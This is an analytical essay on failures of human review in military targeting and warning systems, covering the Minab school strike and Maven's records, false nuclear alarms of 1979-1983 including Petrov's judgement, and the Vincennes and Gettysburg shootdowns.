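There is a strong case that human review failed. People looked at the building repeatedly over seven years, and at least one of them saw that it had become a school, but none corrected the official record. Specialists, lawyers and commanders then had another chance to catch the error before the strike. The satellite images showed a football pitch. If CNN's sources are right, computers had also flagged that records needed review, and people decided to go on.

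In the reviewers' defense, they lacked the information and time that review requires. Staff in February 2026 saw a record that listed the site as a Guard facility, while the remark that contradicted it was in another system, and nobody had brought the two together. Maven draws on many inputs, but if the software takes a building's function from a single record, neither the other inputs nor more specialists reading that record will test it. The reviewers also had only minutes for work that used to take hours.

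For this target, the missing information mattered more than the missing time. If the February staff had received an extra hour but still had only the MIDB record, which said "naval facility", they would probably have approved the target, though they might have used the time to look for more information. Their few minutes would have been enough to read the analyst's remark that the building appeared to be a school, had it been shown beside the record.

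By the same test, the people at either end of the process have less of an excuse. The analysts who reviewed the site between 2019 and 2026 had plenty of time. But it isn't known whether they had the authority to change MIDB or knew that their remarks weren't passed on, so the fault may lie with whoever designed the procedure. Senior commanders could not know about every building, but if they saw warnings about old records, they had the authority to postpone the affected strikes. They were short of time largely because of the decision to hit so many targets on the first day.

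That decision had a military purpose. A surprise attack loses much of its effect if the enemy has a day to disperse ships and missiles, and the planners may have thought that any delay would lead to American deaths. But this reasoning applies more to a missile launcher than to an office building, because a Guard headquarters would still have been there on the second day, even if the officers inside had left.

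Software that automatically launched missiles at whatever MIDB classified as a Guard facility would also have hit the building, so human review did not change the outcome for this target. The reviewers may still have removed many other wrong targets from the list, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many.

### What an automatic cross-check could have caught

In June, Bloomberg reported that some targeting experts hoped for an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project that month. After the strike, Palantir also built functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures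 for how many they miss or how often they flag a sound record.

Several simple checks could have applied to Minab, and they differ a good deal in what they would have found:

| Automatic check | Probable result for the school | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record's age with a limit | Record overdue for review | Commanders reportedly went ahead despite such warnings |
| Search other intelligence systems for the same location | The analyst's 2019 remark | Somebody must first connect the systems |
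| Compare old and new satellite images | A fence, a new entrance and a football pitch | Many changes are harmless |
| Look up the location on public maps | A school, if the map showed one | Maps contain errors, and an enemy can add false entries |
| Compare the target with MIDB's no-strike list | Probably nothing | Both lists depend on the same record |

Searching by location is the most promising of these for Minab because it doesn't need advanced AI. A program would only have to find entries for the same coordinates in two systems and show them on one screen. This is the association step that information fusion began with, applied to written remarks instead of radar echoes.

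Suppose a first-day list has 1,000 targets, of which ten have become civilian buildings. A set of checks flags nine of those ten and about 50 (5%) of the other 990. Reviewing these 59 targets at half an hour each would take about 30 hours, so even Central Command's single remaining specialist could finish in three long days. The checks would still miss one civilian building. If they instead flagged 600 of the 1,000 because most Iranian records were old, the same person would need a month, and commanders in a hurry would be tempted to ignore the flags.

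The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If a strike proceeds unless somebody objects, overworked staff can easily ignore the warning. The software could instead remove a flagged building from the day's list until a named officer has looked at a current image and recorded why the building is a military objective. The removal would also be automatic, but if it were a mistake, a real headquarters might survive until the next day. Iran could exploit the rule by labelling a base as a school on a public map, which would gain it at least a delay. An officer would still have to examine the flagged site, and at Minab the image would have shown a playground.

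## False warnings of nuclear attack

Unlike the planners of the Minab strike, who chose the day of their attack, officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack cannot choose when they must act. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take far less. American officers had to judge such warnings several times in 1979 and 1980, and declassified records describe parts of their response minute by minute. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to make a similar judgment with less help.

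### Two kinds of sensor

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described two ways the system detects missiles. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the burning motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself, within minutes if it comes from a submarine and several minutes later if it comes from the Soviet Union.

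Different things fool satellites and radars. A satellite can mistake sunlight on clouds for a rocket motor, but a radar would find no missile to track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported an attack after receiving echoes from the moon, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records. A satellite that looks for hot exhaust would not make that mistake. For both kinds of sensor to report the same false attack, two unrelated errors would have to happen within minutes of each other and agree on where the missiles were. Two satellites looking at the same bright cloud could easily make the same mistake, so counting both reports would come close to counting one twice.

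In October 1979, Colonel William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had telephoned him at four that morning. One of three radars on the West Coast was reporting, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

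The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. If a second radar had picked it up too, the officers would have known that something was falling, but not whether a submarine had launched it. They would have learned much more from satellite data on the heat of a launch. A more senior reviewer has more authority but no new evidence. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line at once, but that the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

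### Conferences and rare events

Four command posts assessed warnings together: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and that centre's backup. NORAD, which the United States ran jointly with Canada, analysed the data, while SAC controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts, and NORAD also sent its analysis to the other three. Officers could therefore compare NORAD's figures with the sensor data.

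When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers began a series of conferences. Hart and Goldwater counted them from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | Deal with harmless detections and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | The same officers | Decide whether North America might be in danger | 147 |
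| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Final step if the threat persists | 0 |

Routine conferences took place about seven times a day, and those about possible threats about twice a week. One of the four threat assessments concerned the falling rocket body. The others concerned simulated data in November 1979, four real missiles that the Soviet Union launched for training in March 1980, and a faulty component in June 1980. The March missiles came from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that such launches were not unusual, but that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

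The system produced so many alarms because it had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch. Even a good warning system will give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one came every 100 years and the system always detected it. At a rate of four every 18 months, there would be about 267 false threat assessments in a century, so only about one assessment in 268 would concern a real attack. If engineers removed nine tenths of the false alarms, about 27 would remain for each real one.

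An officer who dismissed every alarm would therefore nearly always be right, but would also dismiss a real one. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, Defence Secretary Harold Brown said he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored. The officers' experience also came from a period without an attack. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely, the same kind of alarm would have about a 27% chance of being real. To tell real alarms from false ones, reviewers need evidence about the particular alarm, and the sensors are the best source.

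### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD's display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. Simulated data from a computer test had reached the live displays. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the data formed a recognisable and consistent pattern of attack. Because all the screens showed the same false data, their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

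*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Brown wrote for Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed evidence incompatible with a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the submarine missiles. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, and the officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. They saw no need to convene the missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

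The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that eight minutes passed before NORAD expressed confidence that there was no attack. The two figures may refer to different moments. The difference matters because an American system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast. If these missiles had been real and launched from nearby, some might have landed before the review ended.

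In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. PBS, however, reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown wrote his memo within days and had access to official records, but he was also defending his department, so the disagreement is hard to settle from these accounts.

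Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became defence secretary, tells the most famous story about the incident. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. In 2012, the National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979. But the hour and the number fit June 1980 at least as well, when an alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a fault was writing the digit 2 into the displays. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have combined events from two nights.

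The investigation never fully established how the test data had reached the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money.

### June 1980: a string of twos

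NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These test messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a component in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some zeros with twos. An incident on 28 May lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. It soon showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens took their data by another route and showed nothing. Brown's memo gives the sequence, counted from the first false display:

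| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Under 2 | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer called a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed, and the duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
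| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD assessed that there was no attack, since neither the satellites nor the radars had detected one. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. In November the screens had all shown the same realistic attack, so only the lack of supporting sensor data revealed that it was false. Because military exercises are meant to look real, a person's sense of what an attack looks like is a useful but insufficient check.

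The full process took longer than an intercontinental missile's flight, so in a real attack the missiles would have landed before the conference ended. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference largely to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But procedure required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post when such a conference began. The aircraft took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no danger, which shows that people following a checklist can also act automatically.

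NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it returned. On 6 June, staff deliberately reproduced the fault by running the system in the same configuration. The program did not stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

The suspected chip cost 46 cents, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) testified in 1985 that the eventual fixes to the chip and to the test procedures and facilities had cost over $16 million. Some fixes were simple. NORAD got a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously could not see, and the test message no longer resembled an attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that SAC would no longer put its crews on alert until NORAD expressed at least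 medium confidence in the warning or direct data from the sensors supported it.

The failures had causes beyond a single chip. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 GAO audit, blamed poor management and the attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the task. Brown told Carter after the June alarms that he considered the problem very serious. He later reported that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, so the accepted explanation is probable but unproven.

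### Petrov's judgement in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high political tension of those weeks, as the United States prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

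The satellite system reported first one American missile and eventually five. Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, and people above him decided whether to retaliate. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that no rule set how long he could think, but that every second he delayed left the country's leaders with less time. Specialists who watched for missiles by radar told him they had registered none, but they were only a support service, and the warning on his own screen seemed clear.

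Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a war with only five missiles (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and the missiles should have landed. An investigation later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch.

Part of this reasoning was a guess about American intentions. The guess was sensible, since firing five missiles at a nuclear power invites retaliation with nearly everything that power has. But a small first strike aimed at leaders or command centres was conceivable, and so was an accidental launch. The radar operators' report was also weak evidence at first, because a ground radar cannot detect an intercontinental missile until it rises above the horizon. In the first minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even during a real attack.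 The evidence against an attack became much stronger as the minutes passed and still nothing appeared.

Petrov was right to doubt the satellites, but his success is better evidence of his own judgment than of a sound Soviet procedure. He told the BBC he was convinced that his fellow officers would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could compare information from several command posts and direct sensor feeds, so their conclusion depended less on who was working that night.

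The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate with what survived, not to launch as soon as a warning came in. Senior officers might also have asked the same questions Petrov did. He did remove the danger that frightened leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch because of a false warning caused by sunlight on clouds.

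### Alarms that ended well

All the false alarms in this history ended without a nuclear launch. If one had led to a launch, there might have been nobody left to investigate it. Even if the officers had a 20% chance of getting each of the four threat assessments disastrously wrong, they would still have had about a 41% chance of avoiding disaster in all four, and the record would look the same as it does now. The 147 conferences about possible threats are somewhat better evidence of reliable human judgment, but most concerned events that were much easier to dismiss than a display showing many incoming missiles.

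The people describing the alarms also had an interest in being reassuring. NORAD briefers told Hart that almost from the start they had thought the November 1979 warning was very probably false, yet fighters had taken off. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements could be accurate, because there were many steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thought that officials had grown too confident. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse, the officers might have trusted the screens for longer.

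Review could also delay the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that came just after a series of false data. They had noticed confusion at the command posts even after everyone agreed that the June data were wrong. An enemy might cause such confusion on purpose.

SAC started its bombers' engines first and checked the warning afterwards, because the bombers needed every minute to escape and the crews could shut the engines down again. The new rule after June 1980 reduced needless alerts but gave up some of that escape time. This may have been worth it, because even a reversible step can have consequences if the other side sees it. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, and an official could not guarantee that they would not.

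After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter in a message passed on by Vance (1979), the US secretary of state. Brezhnev demanded that such errors be excluded completely, but no warning system can promise that without becoming less sensitive and more likely to miss a real attack. He also objected, more reasonably, that the world could come to the brink of war without the president knowing. The conferences kept uncertain alarms away from the president, which protected him from deciding on bad data but would have left him less time to respond to a real attack.

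How long a country can wait before responding to a warning depends on whether its forces would survive an attack. A president whose submarines could still retaliate can wait for radar confirmation, or even for the first explosions, but one who fears losing his land-based missiles has a reason to launch them before they are hit. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s once American war plans included launching under attack. Making the forces harder to destroy allows more time for review than a faster computer can.

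In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Leaders who expect retaliation even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the system leaves the final judgement to a small crew with very little information, who could mistake a communications failure for the death of the leadership.

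### Commitments to human control

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no treaty, inspections or penalties. Biden left office two months later, and it is uncertain in 2026 how far the statement still guides either government. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

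The word "informing" matters because in June 1980 people controlled every decision about nuclear weapons, and the error came from equipment that prepared information for them. A government could keep the promise made in Lima and still use an AI model to determine which detections reach the duty officers and how threatening they look. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people normally can't tell how an AI model reached its assessment, so they can't be sure that it is right. In June 1980 the duty officers could at least compare NORAD's figures with what the satellites and radars were detecting. A promise of human control would be more useful if it guaranteed that officers could make this comparison.

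## The USS Vincennes and the USS Gettysburg

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In 2024 another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed a second. Both ships had Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, and on both a person decided to fire. In the worst of the nuclear false alarms, officers checked the sensors and found no missiles, but the cruisers' sensors showed real aircraft, and the crews had minutes to decide whose they were.

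### How Aegis builds a track

Aegis begins with a powerful radar, the SPY-1. The ship's computers open a track for each object it detects and record the bearing, distance, altitude, course and speed. The radar can follow many objects at once, but the operators on the Vincennes could not tell from it whether an aircraft was large or small and needed other information to identify it.

One source is IFF, in which a ship queries an aircraft and the aircraft replies in one of several modes. In 1988 only military aircraft answered in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft could answer in Mode III. Many replies also include the aircraft's altitude. American forces now use Mode 5, an encrypted mode that only friendly equipment can answer.

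A warship also gets data from other ships and aircraft. The Vincennes exchanged tracks with nearby warships over a radio network called Link 11. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that friendly aircraft on the newer Link 16 automatically broadcast their position and identity. The Gettysburg also had Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which lets ships pool their radar measurements and build shared tracks.

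The computers then have to match each IFF reply and each network message to the right track. Large screens show the crew a symbol for each track. An operator can select, or "hook", a symbol to read its details on a small screen at his console. In 1988 the large screens could not show altitude.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with the *Vincennes*'s magnetic tapes, which recorded the tracks second by second. The tapes did not record what the captain and his main advisers had on their own displays.

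On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the two ships opened fire, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, on a regular flight to Dubai, 27 minutes late. The table gives local time, distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and altitudes in feet.

| Time | Aircraft's distance and altitude on the tapes | What happened on the Vincennes |
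|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator marked the track as unknown and assumed hostile |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
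| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, decided to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator soon began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The airliner climbed throughout the flight and stayed inside its airway. The ship's recordings differ from the crew's reports on nearly every point that mattered:

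| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude near the end | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the centre line and apparently moving into an attack position |

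The frigate USS Sides also recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF code, which corroborates the tapes. The Pentagon's first public account followed the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the errors in public statements by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including his claims that the plane was diving and had left its air corridor.

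### Where the false readings came from

The identification supervisor probably did see a military IFF code, but from another aircraft. His console picked up replies from a set area, which he had to move himself to follow an aircraft he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 miles in that time, so the console was still picking up replies from the airport after the airliner had left. Fogarty thought the code came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and that the weather had carried its signal unusually far. American intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iran's F-14s.

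This was an association error made by a person. The main computers never attached the Mode II reply to the airliner's track, and when another operator queried the aircraft again, he got only a Mode III reply. But the supervisor had already announced a possible F-14 over the crew's voice circuits, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began calling out the distance whenever the circuit was free. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer may have given only distances, which others took for altitudes, or that he confused the two figures on his screen. The first explanation is plausible because the aircraft was at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. Someone who then heard "eleven, ten, nine" could easily have thought it had lost 2,000 feet. The figure of 7,800 feet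 was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The aircraft's track number also changed. The Vincennes first reported it over Link 11 as track 4474, but it was renumbered 4131 when it was more than 30 miles away, probably because another ship had also picked it up and the network kept only one number. The number 4474 then reappeared on an aircraft about 110 miles from the ship. At 10:22 one of the crew hooked 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

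Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and concluded that the network had not mixed up the tracks. But a person who remembered the airliner's old track number and entered it again would still have seen another aircraft's data. The crew reported a speed of 445 knots, which is closer to the other aircraft's 448 than to the airliner's 380. This may be a coincidence, and a five-second look at an aircraft at 11,900 feet would not by itself have suggested a dive.

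### How expectation shaped the reading

The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle that April, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor.

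Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he reported a dive although his own screen showed a climb. This explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody could observe what the coordinator had read.

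No one checked his report as it passed up the chain. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the captain's air defence adviser could have seen the true altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Three other operators also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. If they had got it from the coordinator over the voice circuit, their belief would not be additional evidence of a descent.

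One officer did question the label. At about 10:21 he saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the preparations to fire continued.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship from a partly military airfield, ignored the warnings and emitted no radar signals that would identify it. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

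Crowe's reasons are weaker than they look, because most of them would also be true of an airliner. A flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would fly towards a ship that lay under its airway. Its pilot would probably not hear the warnings, since pilots are busy during take-off and airliners do not normally listen to the military frequency. Even on the civilian emergency frequency, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The Airbus's weather radar could have identified it as an airliner, but none of the three American ships detected the radar. In Bayesian terms, evidence that is about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter should hardly change the odds that the aircraft is a fighter.

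Those odds did not clearly favour a fighter either. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft, about four a day, and only two commercial ones. A crew that remembered the challenges would have expected a military aircraft, but counting the scheduled flights would have made it less sure. The comparison is rough, because the ships did not challenge every aircraft and the gun battle made a military flight more likely.

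The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, had already decided that the aircraft was no threat. He considered how far it would pass from his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and earlier experience. Two of his crew also thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and recalled telling another officer, who did not remember hearing it. Rogers never received the captain's assessment, which was made separately and from reliable data. It did not prove that the Vincennes was safe, because the captain was judging the danger to his own ship, which the aircraft was not approaching.

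The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew. The inquiry did fault one officer for not properly verifying the information he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### The Gettysburg's night in the Red Sea

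In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was directing air defence for the group of ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had just begun attacking the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup roughly means speaking up strongly when something looks wrong.

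The summary does not mention the equipment, which features heavily in press accounts of the 152-page investigation. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times describe a ship on which almost every means of recognising a friendly jet had a weakness that night:

| Source of information | How it should have helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
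| IFF | Show a jet's encrypted reply | Old replies stayed on screen, and some Mode 5 replies did not appear |
| Link 16 | Show a jet's own report of its position and identity | It was down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks |
| CEC | Connect IFF replies with tracks that several ships shared | The IFF replies did not always match the shared tracks |
| The ship's radar | Follow the jets back to the carrier | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
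| A radar aircraft overhead | Give a separate view of the same airspace | Its radar was having problems |
| Flight plans and radio calls | Show which jets were still in the air | Plans changed, and some calls went unacknowledged |

According to an account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The figure is second-hand, and a breakdown may mean anything from a brief flicker to a complete failure. Navy officials later said that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

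The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and it took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. The first strike aircraft took off at around 5 p.m. universal time. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles instead. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object. The ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending the group, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

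By late evening, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A new shift had taken over while jets were still returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Two returning Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile, although the investigation found that several pieces of data should have shown it was friendly.

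Both beliefs were dangerous. Suppose that friendly jets near the carrier outnumber incoming missiles by 50 to 1, and that a missile never sends a friendly IFF reply. If working IFF fails to show a friendly jet's reply only 1% of the time, a missing reply is 100 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet. The odds that the contact is a missile become 100 to 50, or a 67% chance. But if faulty IFF fails to show half of all friendly replies, a missing reply is only twice as likely with a missile, and the chance is about 4%. Someone who also believes that every friendly jet has landed will start with much lower odds than 50 to 1 that the contact is friendly, and may think that only an enemy can be left in the air.

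The radar gap could have added to the confusion. If a ship loses a friendly aircraft's track and later detects the aircraft again, the new track may lack the old one's identification. Eyer believes this happened. In his account, an operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but after the helicopter landed and the radar detected the jet again, the crew mistook it for a missile. He wrote before the Navy released its investigation, so his account needs confirmation.

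### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 p.m. universal time, in the early hours of 22 December locally, the Gettysburg fired its first missile. The jet's crew thought at first that the missile was heading for a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected. About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet, whose pilot accelerated and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

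The strike group's legal officer was the first person outside the cruiser to notice a problem, when he saw blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the strike group's commander, had the authority to stop the engagement. According to the investigation, he gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ also reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

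The launches were only about a minute apart, so a cease-fire order would have had to come very quickly to prevent the second. The remaining four minutes still mattered, because the crew had already targeted a third jet and nobody had established that the firing was over. The officers needed much less evidence to order a pause than to identify every aircraft. Pausing was risky if a real missile was on its way, but a jet's crew had just reported that the ship was shooting at them.

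The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited what he knew. He handed over command a month later. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published what disciplinary action it took.

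### Sound data misread, faulty data trusted

On the Vincennes, people misread data that were mostly right. The tapes showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but the captain heard that it was a descending F-14. On the Gettysburg, the systems for recognising friendly aircraft were unreliable, and the crew acted as though the systems were working. The contrast is not complete, because the Vincennes also had a badly designed IFF control, and at least one screen in the Truman's group showed friendly tracks while the Gettysburg was firing. The cases still call for different remedies, because a clearer display helps people read good data but can also make bad data more convincing.

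Both crews also began by assuming that an unidentified aircraft might be an enemy. The Vincennes marked the airliner as assumed hostile before anyone had examined it. By Eyer's account, the Gettysburg's group was under orders to shoot down anything it had not positively identified as friendly. Such a rule reduces the chance of missing an enemy, but any fault in the identification system can then cause a false alarm.

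The investigations did not test whether other arrangements would have prevented these shootdowns, so the answers below are inferences.

| Change | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Uncertain | Only if someone used it to call the carrier |
| A better display | Probably | Probably, if it showed which systems had failed |
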